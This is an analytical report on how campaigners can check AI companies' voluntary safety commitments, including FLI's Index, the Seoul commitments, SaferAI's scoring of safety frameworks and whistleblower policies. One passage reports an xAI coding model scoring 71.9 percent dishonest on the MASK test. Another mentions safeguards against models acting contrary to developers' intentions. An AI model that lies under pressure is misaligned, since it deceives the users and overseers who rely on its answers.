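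FLI is an advocacy body. It ran the 2023 pause letter, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and FLI lists that call among its own projects. Another is whether the company answered FLI's survey. Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. Such a panel will probably grade every company harshly, so the ranking may be more reliable than the letter grades. Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls, which would affect the ranking as well as the grades.

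Transparency scores offer only a partial check on AI companies, because a company can be very open about its data and computing power without committing to hold back a dangerous model. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that in an index by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, average transparency among AI companies fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. xAI tied for last with 14 points, which fits FLI's low opinion of it. IBM came first with 95, yet it was one of the Seoul signatories that still had no safety framework in December 2025.

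FLI's method is better at finding missing policies than policies that companies don't follow. Its staff can't verify what companies report about themselves, so they have to assume that official accounts are true. They learn of breaches mostly from journalists, lawsuits and employees. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, for example, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

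Even so, the Index supports part of the defenders' reply. The panel could criticise four leading developers for weakening their pledges to pause because those pledges were on record. By contrast, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" on accountability at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

There is less evidence that companies change course when critics hold them to their public commitments. The four developers with weakened pledges still took the top four places in FLI's Index, largely because the others had done even less. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the Index was already affecting discussions inside companies, and took the growing response to its survey as evidence that they care, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported responses from five of the eight companies FLI was then grading.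 In July 2026, five of nine responded, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition.

An empty promise is therefore useful to critics if they keep up the pressure, but harmful if they relax. Campaigners have some control over this because they decide how warmly to praise a company and whether to keep asking for the rest of their demands.

### Tests for a symbolic concession

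Before calling a concession a victory, a campaigner can ask:

- What has to happen next, and has it happened? In the pay study, every company that granted awards did so when it announced its plan. None of the 102 empty plans came to life later in the period studied. Safety work may take longer to start than a bonus scheme, but a company that means it should be able to name the first test, report or appointment and give a date.
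- Who can make the company follow through? The buyback study suggests looking for someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive. FLI's reviewers wanted OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.
- Has the policy ever cost the company anything? Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.
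- If the company kept the policy perfectly, which accident or misuse would become less likely? An interviewer later pressed Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. A company can keep to its rule and still be unable to say what the rule prevented.
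- Do executives cite the policy as a reason to refuse the next demand or oppose a law? If so, it may be relieving pressure in the way the empty pay plans did.

A missed deadline is stronger evidence of safety-washing than a policy that has not yet constrained the company. A new policy may not have been tested, so campaigners should reassess it after the company's next major release, when following the policy and launching on time are most likely to conflict.

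## Writing a demand that outsiders can check

A campaign can say a company missed a deadline only if the demand set one. Likewise, it can hold the company to other terms only if the demand spells them out, because the company will interpret whatever the campaigners leave open.

### The parts of a checkable demand

A complete demand specifies who must act, what they must do, which models are covered, what triggers the obligation, when it is due, what evidence will show compliance, who will check it, what exceptions apply, how the terms can be amended, and what happens after a breach.

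A demand has to name a company that can perform the act. All the signatories of the White House commitments promised to guard their model weights, including companies that mostly don't develop models. Their promises protect very little. If the company is large, naming a division or an executive also helps, because staff then can't pass campaigners from one department to another.

The act should be something that two strangers would both recognise. "Protecting children", another of the White House promises, fails that test. To show that it kept the promise, Meta could cite its partnerships with two child protection organisations, while critics who disagreed could cite the encryption on its platforms, which prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The demand should also list the models it covers, because otherwise the company can report only on its safest ones.

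The trigger is a specified event, and the deadline is how long the company has to act after it. "Publish the results within 30 days" is unclear because the 30 days could run from the end of training, the first use inside the company or the public launch. Without a deadline, a company can always say that its report is on the way.

Campaigners should specify the evidence they will accept. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but didn't say that its reward scheme covered its AI systems. A demand for published terms that name those systems would have settled whether it did. The demand should also name a checker who can get that evidence. In the Seoul commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, companies promise to share what they can't publish with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, "as appropriate", which gives no particular body a right to ask for it.

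Exceptions are often reasonable. The Seoul signatories may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. But each company decides for itself whether an exception applies, and the text doesn't require it to disclose that it withheld anything. A narrower exception would require the company to list what it left out and why.

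A company will probably want to change its promise at some point. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists update procedures as a common feature of developers' safety policies. Without a rule for amendments, a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it just before it falls due. The rule can require the company to give notice of changes and reasons for them, and can keep the old terms in force for models the company is about to release.

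The last part of the demand is the consequence of a breach. Campaigners can't fine a company, but they can announce beforehand that they will respond to a breach by publicising it, protesting or taking it to legislators. They should threaten only what they are ready to do.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues had to supply many of these missing parts when they scored 16 companies for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. For the promise to attack models in search of dangerous behaviour, for example, they checked separately whether the company's own staff did it, whether outsiders did it, and whether the attacks covered all the listed risks.

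The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76 percent) and blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording.

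The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only in July 2024 and had much less time than the others to publish anything. The averages also varied widely by commitment:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
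| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Attacking models to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Guarding model weights | 17% or 23% |

The researchers give both figures for model weights. The figures differ because the researchers list Palantir at 0 percent in one place and 100 percent in another.

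A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well and not say how, partly because a detailed description could help a thief. But the need for secrecy can't excuse every zero. Each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so companies can disclose something without giving away their defences.

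High scores can mislead too. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on marking such content. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. And because the researchers relied on company documents, a score of 1 often means only that the company claimed to have acted.

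These scores are out of date. They describe what companies had published by the end of 2024, and the companies have since replaced their flagship models and revised many of their policies.

Wang and her colleagues made three recommendations, which have held up better. Governments should word commitments precisely and specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They should tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. They should also enable the public to verify the commitments, for example by having each company report, six months after signing, what it did about each promise. The researchers particularly wanted companies to explain in these reports whether they had changed their actions because of the commitments. That would help answer the harder question of whether a promise constrained anyone, although the answer would rely on the company's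 own account of what it would have done otherwise.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

In 2025 Google and its critics disagreed for five months about whether the company had broken the Seoul commitments, even though they agreed on most of the facts.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and announced that it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins" on standard tests. It published no safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the model was ready for full launch. TIME later reported that Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

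Reporters also asked Google whether government testers had examined the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had done with earlier Gemini models. Google did not answer, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It gave results for five automated tests, each as a change from an older Gemini model. For example, the rate at which the model broke Google's safety rules on text was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google said it had also run the dangerous-capability tests in its safety framework, but gave no results for them and did not mention outside testers. Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

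Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he suspected that Google either had not finished its testing or had adopted a policy of withholding results until full launch, but outsiders couldn't tell which. Google told the reporters that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

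On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the missing results. The company had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though not yet dangerous ones. It now mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them.

PauseAI took up the case and protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. Its ultimate goal was still a halt to frontier development, but PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* described a much smaller request, that Google honour promises it had already made. On 29 August the group released an open letter to Demis Hassabis with the same demands, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories asked Google DeepMind to:

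- define "deployment" so that it includes any model the public can use;
- publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
- disclose which government agencies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that AISI had received the model only after the 25 March release.

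### Words that left room for dispute

The Seoul text does not define "deploy" and gives few dates apart from the deadline for publishing a safety framework, so each side could read the same phrases in its own favour.

| Wording | Critics' reading | What a company can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks "before deploying" a model | Before anyone outside can use it | We tested it ourselves first, and an experimental release isn't full deployment |
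| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Have outsiders test it before release | We decide when outside testing is appropriate |
| "Publicly report" capabilities and limitations | On the day of release | We reported, and the text sets no date |
| Explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved | Name the testers, including governments | We mentioned outside testers, and the text doesn't require names |

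The critics had a weak case on the late report. Google had not promised to publish a safety report in time for users to read it, though most readers would expect that. Google also said it had tested the model internally before release, which outsiders could not disprove. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

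PauseAI's charge that Google had explicitly broken its promise to explain outsiders' involvement was stronger. Under the words "if at all", a company can answer that no outsider was involved, but it must still answer. Google gave no answer in its first model card or when reporters asked about government testers. But the promise had no deadline, so Google could supply the names in August and maintain that it had kept its word.

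The parliamentarians' letter fixed some of this wording but left other gaps. It defined deployment by public access, so a publicly available model counted as deployed even if Google called it "experimental." But the second demand let Google choose "a specific timeline," so Google could have satisfied it by promising every report within a year. The signatories also set no date for a reply and named no consequence for refusing.

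### Rewriting one promise

The promise about outsiders' involvement is a good one to rewrite because most of the necessary facts are simple. PauseAI could have put the following demand to Google (the time limits are illustrative).

| Part | Clause |
|---|---|
| Actor | Google, with the chief executive of Google DeepMind responsible for compliance. |
| Act | Publish a statement naming every outside organisation, including government bodies, that has tested the model for dangerous capabilities, with the dates of its access and the risks it tested for. If there were none, say so. |
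| Models covered | Every new Gemini model, and every adapted version that Google offers separately, whether Google calls it experimental, a preview or final. |
| Trigger | The moment when any member of the public can first use the model, free or paid. |
| Deadline | The same day. |
| Evidence | The dated statement on the model's public page, and confirmation from each tester of its own dates. |
| Checker | PauseAI, which compares the statement with the launch date and contacts the testers. Google permits them to answer. |
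| Exceptions | Google may leave out details that would help someone misuse the model, if it states that it has done so and why. It may not leave out names or dates. |
| Amendments | Google gives 60 days' public notice of any change, with reasons. The old terms apply to every model released before the notice runs out. |
| Consequence | PauseAI publishes any breach within a week and asks the parliamentarians who signed its letter to raise it with ministers. |

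A same-day deadline is fair here because Google already knows who has tested its model. But requiring a full report of the results on launch day could push staff to rush the tests or the writing, so a campaign might reasonably allow 30 days. The public would then use the model for up to a month without seeing the results.

Under these terms, the 2025 argument would have been short. Google would have had to publish the list on 25 March, and anyone could have checked that evening whether it had. According to Google's later account, the list could not have included AISI.

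The demand is still modest. Google could comply by announcing that no outsider had tested the model. None of the ten clauses would require it to give testers access, so getting them adequate access takes a separate demand. But publicly admitting that no outsider had tested a flagship model would be embarrassing, so the duty to publish might give Google some reason to invite testers earlier.

### What precision costs

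When a rule is precise, a company can see exactly which cases it doesn't cover. In April 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for a new model, GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since other OpenAI models beat it on many tests. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than an earlier model, GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had shown some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld it. The public didn't know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

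Google's model card pointed to another possible loophole. Google planned one detailed technical report per "model family", and Bankston worried that this would exclude versions adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. The redraft therefore covers adapted versions, but Google could still try to avoid it by opening a model to 100,000 "selected partners" and arguing that none of them was a member of the public.

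One way to protect against loopholes is to state the demand's purpose, such as "so that people can know who has tested a model before they use it". If Google then met the trigger's wording but defeated its purpose, outsiders could see that it had. A purpose is vaguer than a rule, so including one brings back some of the argument that precise wording was meant to prevent. It works best as a supplement to the specific clauses, which decide ordinary cases, while the purpose helps critics explain why a loophole matters.

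Precise rules can also become outdated. In July 2023 the White House limited its commitments to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments would eventually cover fairly ordinary models. If it meant the day of each release, a developer could avoid them whenever a stronger model was already on sale. In September the White House limited the commitments for the next eight signatories to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could then exclude any model slightly weaker than its flagship.

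Tying the redraft to public access avoids naming models that will soon be obsolete, but it leaves out any model that a company uses only internally, however capable. Campaigners can set a date, perhaps a year ahead, to review the definitions. The company will propose its own changes at that review, so it is safer to keep the old terms in force until both sides agree on new ones.

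## Demands to publish a safety framework

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish a safety framework. Anyone could check whether a company had published one, but it was much harder to tell whether the company had agreed in it to do anything differently.

### Who met the deadline

The Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories on a public tracker. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

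Twelve of the sixteen companies had published something. An early list by METR includes ten of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, which labelled its document a draft. Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its own devices, and IBM had published a summary of its existing practices. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

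Meta had a framework, but The Midas Project counted it among the ten companies that fell short. Under the Seoul text, companies had to publish a framework, explain how they chose their danger thresholds, and give examples of situations they would find intolerable. A closing note in AGORA's copy adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The Midas Project found the thresholds vague at every company that had set any.

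The deadline seems to have produced documents. In August 2024 METR compared three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 METR's *Common Elements* (2025) listed twelve. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed the commitments three days before the deadline, and Nvidia published its framework in time for the March count. In December METR listed the same twelve companies, so being visibly late for ten months had not led the other signatories to publish.

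When the commitments first came out, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that people might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless framework. It said people mostly noted which companies had a framework and paid almost no attention to what the existing ones contained.

### What a framework needs in order to constrain

Suppose a developer is worried that criminals will use its model for hacking. To constrain the developer, its framework has to settle four things:

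- The risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company will accept. An example is a chance of less than 1 percent a year of causing more than $500 million in damage.
- A measurable threshold that shows when the risk has risen, such as the model completing half of a set of expert hacking tasks.
- A matching safeguard with a measurable standard of its own, such as the share of attacks it has to block.
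- A named decision-maker, who has to stop the release if the safeguard falls short.

The numbers have to fit together. Say the company estimates that a model over the threshold, released without safeguards, would create a 4 percent chance a year of that much damage. If the safeguards remove a share *s* of the risk, the company needs

4% × (1 − s) < 1%, so s > 0.75

A filter that removes 60 percent of a 4 percent risk leaves 1.6 percent, which is above the stated tolerance, so the decision-maker has to hold the model back. The 4 and 60 percent are invented, and real estimates would be much rougher. Without a stated tolerance, the company could call the filter "adequate" and nobody could show that it was wrong.

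Published frameworks include some measurable definitions and thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI (2025) sets its line for catastrophic misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept. OpenAI also has a fairly measurable threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if, for several months, OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Most companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without defining "meaningful".

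### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gave each company between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, with lower scores for "we may consider" than for "we will".

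Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The Emirati company G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers also built a composite from the highest score any company got on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Composite of best clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
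| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could borrow much of this from banks and nuclear operators but haven't. Only G42 had a dedicated risk committee of managers, and seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits of AI risk. In risk analysis even the composite is poor, perhaps because good methods don't exist yet.

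Companies hedged most on the most burdensome commitments. No company scored above 50 percent for its promise to halt if safeguards prove insufficient. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system that would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of catastrophe, so it could leave the system running and still keep its word. Meta's threshold covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a Meta model could fall outside it if a rival's model were equally dangerous.

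Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working. xAI's February draft had promised outside testing of its safeguards and "immediate" notice to law enforcement of an imminent threat. The August version dropped the promise of testing and said that xAI "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also changed "will" to "may" in its commitment to update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, and allowed itself to justify a release on the grounds that the model added little risk beyond that of competitors' models.

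Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The Seoul signatories had promised to give public reasons for any change, so the unexplained revisions arguably broke that promise too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, but it explained why at length, which at least gave critics an argument to answer.

The scores depend on a good deal of judgement. SaferAI, whose staff helped devise the risk management model behind the criteria, also helped write G42's framework, which came third. xAI earned 50 percent for leadership commitment partly because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security". The study reports that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse. But xAI's August framework requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which looks like such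 a standard. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

### When a framework meets a release

A study of this kind scores a company's document rather than its conduct, so a careful company with a thin document scores badly and a company that ignores an impressive one scores well. At xAI, document and conduct differed widely. The company missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 to finish its draft, as The Midas Project pointed out (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July it released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report, which Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted with Musk's own warnings about AI. In hacking tests, Grok 4 exceeded the limits in xAI's draft, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

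In its framework, xAI wrote that it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a standard test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A week later, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on The Midas Project's monitoring. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, though the limit included no such exception. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute still recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey answers.

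xAI's limit was very lax, since it let a model lie 49 percent of the time. But because it was a number, outsiders could catch the company exceeding it within days. OpenAI's wording was harder for them to check. In February 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher read the Preparedness Framework as requiring models with that rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to their developers' intentions. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

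The frameworks have also changed since SaferAI scored them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 a few months later, according to METR's list. xAI published a new version in December 2025, which it says complies with California's frontier AI law (xAI, 2025), and replaced it in June 2026 (xAI, 2026). The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to which company has the best framework now, but are more useful as a catalogue of clauses that companies have been willing to write.

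### Asking each company to match its best peer

Based on the composite score, campaigners could demand that a company's clause on each point be at least as strong as the strongest one a peer has already published. These are some of the strongest clauses SaferAI found.

| Question | Strongest clause | Company and score |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | A named officer approves relevant training and release decisions | Anthropic, 75% |
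| Who can overrule management? | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | OpenAI, 90% |
| When must the company repeat its tests? | At fixed intervals, and after set increases in computing power | Anthropic, 100% |
| Who checks compliance? | Outside auditors, every year | G42, 90% |
| Has anyone rehearsed an emergency? | Regular safety drills | Nvidia, 75% |

A company can't easily call a clause impossible when a competitor has published it. Copying competitors' clauses could also raise a company's score a lot. Google DeepMind got 12 percent for governance, and would get 75 percent if it copied the best governance clause on every point. Since the four parts count equally, its overall score would rise by (75 − 12) / 4, or about 16 points, to 36 percent. That would have put it ahead of Anthropic, and it wouldn't have needed new ideas about how to measure danger.

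One weakness of the demand is that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI treated as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company whose models are nowhere near a danger threshold gives up little by promising annual audits, since the auditors are unlikely to stop anything. Google could fairly reply that G42's promise doesn't show how much the same promise would constrain Google. Campaigners will have a stronger case if they quote a direct rival wherever one has a good enough clause.

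The standard can also fall if the company with the strongest clause deletes it. Other companies then have less to match, and a leading company that finds its own promise inconvenient has one more reason to drop it. Campaigners can prevent this by using the strongest clause published by a fixed date, even if the company has since withdrawn it. They should also quote that clause in full, because companies could otherwise dispute which clause is strongest.

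Matching the best existing practice on every point would still leave large gaps. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, and none scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. A campaign that asks only for what some company already does would miss both, so campaigners need to demand them separately.

A company could also copy every clause without following any of them, so I would not treat all 65 criteria as equally worth a campaign's time.

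The audit clause deserves priority because it provides evidence of whether the company follows the other clauses. Anthropic's audit clause covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked, so a campaign should ask for both. A first demand on Google DeepMind might have three parts: name the executive who approves each release, have a board committee review that decision and let the board reverse it, and publish the results of a yearly outside audit. In SaferAI's study, the company scored 10 percent or less on all three subjects.

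### The defence of flexible wording

Companies have a serious reason for writing "may", because nobody knows at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous, or which tests would reveal it. A company that commits to a numerical threshold today might later have to hold back a harmless model, or might release a dangerous one because it passed a bad test. Gallagher reports a related argument about legislation from the policy writer Dean Ball, who says that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead.

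Firm thresholds can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed a threshold, it would have had to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but another company might.

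Scientific uncertainty excuses only some vague clauses. It helps explain why even the composite framework scored only 39 percent on risk analysis, but a company doesn't need better science to name the person who approves a release, publish its reasons for a revision or hire an auditor. Governance is the area where the typical company is furthest behind what its peers have already written, and most of that gap has little to do with the science of measuring danger.

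Karnofsky's objection is harder to answer, but vague wording doesn't remove the pressure he describes. The company still wants to release its model, and a vague threshold lets its staff give in without outsiders noticing. Having someone else run or check the tests would address the problem more directly.

Campaigners can accept provisional numbers for the thresholds. They could ask a company to publish its best current estimate, explain it and set a date for reviewing it. The company could then revise the number as the evidence changed, as long as it published its reasons and did not apply a looser number to a model it was already testing.

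## Demands on whistleblower policies

If a developer's staff gave in to the pressure Karnofsky described and declared a dangerous model safe, their test report could look just like an honest one, but the people who ran the tests would know the difference. Employees can also see who has access to the model weights and how the company uses a powerful model before outsiders know about it. Demands that outsiders can't fully check therefore depend partly on whether an employee who notices a breach can safely report it.

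Many employees would go to their own company first, and that can be dangerous. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which rewards people who report financial misconduct. About 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, while people who did so accounted for 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. If the 75 percent held for all whistleblowers, those who started inside were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't:

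(95 / 75) / (5 / 25) ≈ 6.3

This is a rough estimate, because successful whistleblowers may not be typical. Part of the gap probably exists because managers can't retaliate for reports they don't know about.

### Four demands in one

"Protect whistleblowers" can mean at least four things, which differ in what they cost and who can check them.

| Demand | Who can check it | What the company gives up |
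|---|---|---|
| Publish the policy | Anyone | Very little |
| Report how the policy performs | Anyone can read the figures, but only an auditor can confirm them | Staff time, and possibly some embarrassment |
| Protect reports about breaches of the safety framework | Anyone can read the clause, but only a dispute tests it | Freedom to punish staff who expose a broken promise |
| Drop non-disparagement terms | Departing staff, who see the contracts | Control over what former staff say |

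The third demand matters because a company can break its own safety framework without breaking any law, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. California's frontier AI law also covers some reports of catastrophic danger. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

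A company can fill part of this gap in its own policy. In a late-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they protected staff who reported breaches of their safety frameworks, while xAI listed only violations of law.

Such a promise may still be unenforceable. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that US technology companies typically employ people "at will", with contract terms that let management dismiss them whatever the policy says. A stronger demand would be for a right that employees can enforce in court.

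### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 OpenAI was criticised for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from speaking ill of the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Refusing to sign could cost someone a large part of their past pay. The Information reported that OpenAI later removed the condition. In July insiders also complained that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. Transformer reported that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such reports.

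In June, between these two disputes, current and former AI employees published an open letter, "Right to Warn". They argued that, without effective government oversight of AI companies, they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", as quoted by AIWI. The letter's demand for a verifiably anonymous reporting channel would require much more than publishing a policy, because a company would have to build a channel that its own managers couldn't use to identify the person reporting.

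OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, the first frontier developer to do so.

### The campaign to publish

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in Washington on 30 July 2025 with the backing of more than 30 organisations and experts. *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (AIWI, 2025) names six developers. All six already met what AIWI calls Level 0, for example by stating in general terms that they have a policy or forbid retaliation, but only OpenAI had reached Level 1.

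A company can meet Level 1, the published policy, with a thin document. AIWI lists investigation deadlines, appeals and individually enforceable rights only as examples of what a company might include. It gave OpenAI Level 1 for a three-page document that promised whistleblowers no feedback and left its legal force unclear. Level 2, which covers outcomes and effectiveness, is harder to satisfy with such a document.

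In December 2025, Anthropic became the second company to publish a whistleblowing policy. The document covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic kept its wider whistleblowing policy private. Reports went to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance and have it reviewed internally and externally, which AIWI called a first among frontier developers.

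In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblower policy with a thirteen-page one. AIWI had sent it 13 recommendations and judged that the new policy fully or partly addressed eight. OpenAI promised to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing a retaliation case. AIWI can't take full credit for the changes, since OpenAI said it was already revising the policy, and the new text refers to California's law.

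In the most recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July 2026 Index, two of the six companies had published their whistleblower policies, one of them only in part. The table also gives two sets of FLI scores, out of 10, for the quality of each company's policy. The first set comes from FLI's mid-2025 grading and the second from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

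| Company | What was public by June 2026 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | Not graded | Not graded | 0.5 |

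No company had reached Level 2. Some companies in other industries do publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent did so.

### How FLI grades a policy

FLI scores each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with some additions specific to AI. It gives 0 where it has no information. The items fall into five areas, and the overall score is the average of the five area scores. Anthropic's July 2026 score works out as follows:

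| Area | Score |
|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8.25 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7.0 |
| Investigations | 3.0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10.0 |
| Average | 5.65 |

Anthropic scored well on what staff could report but badly on what happened after they reported it. For example, it scored 0 for both offering an appeal and giving whistleblowers feedback within three months.

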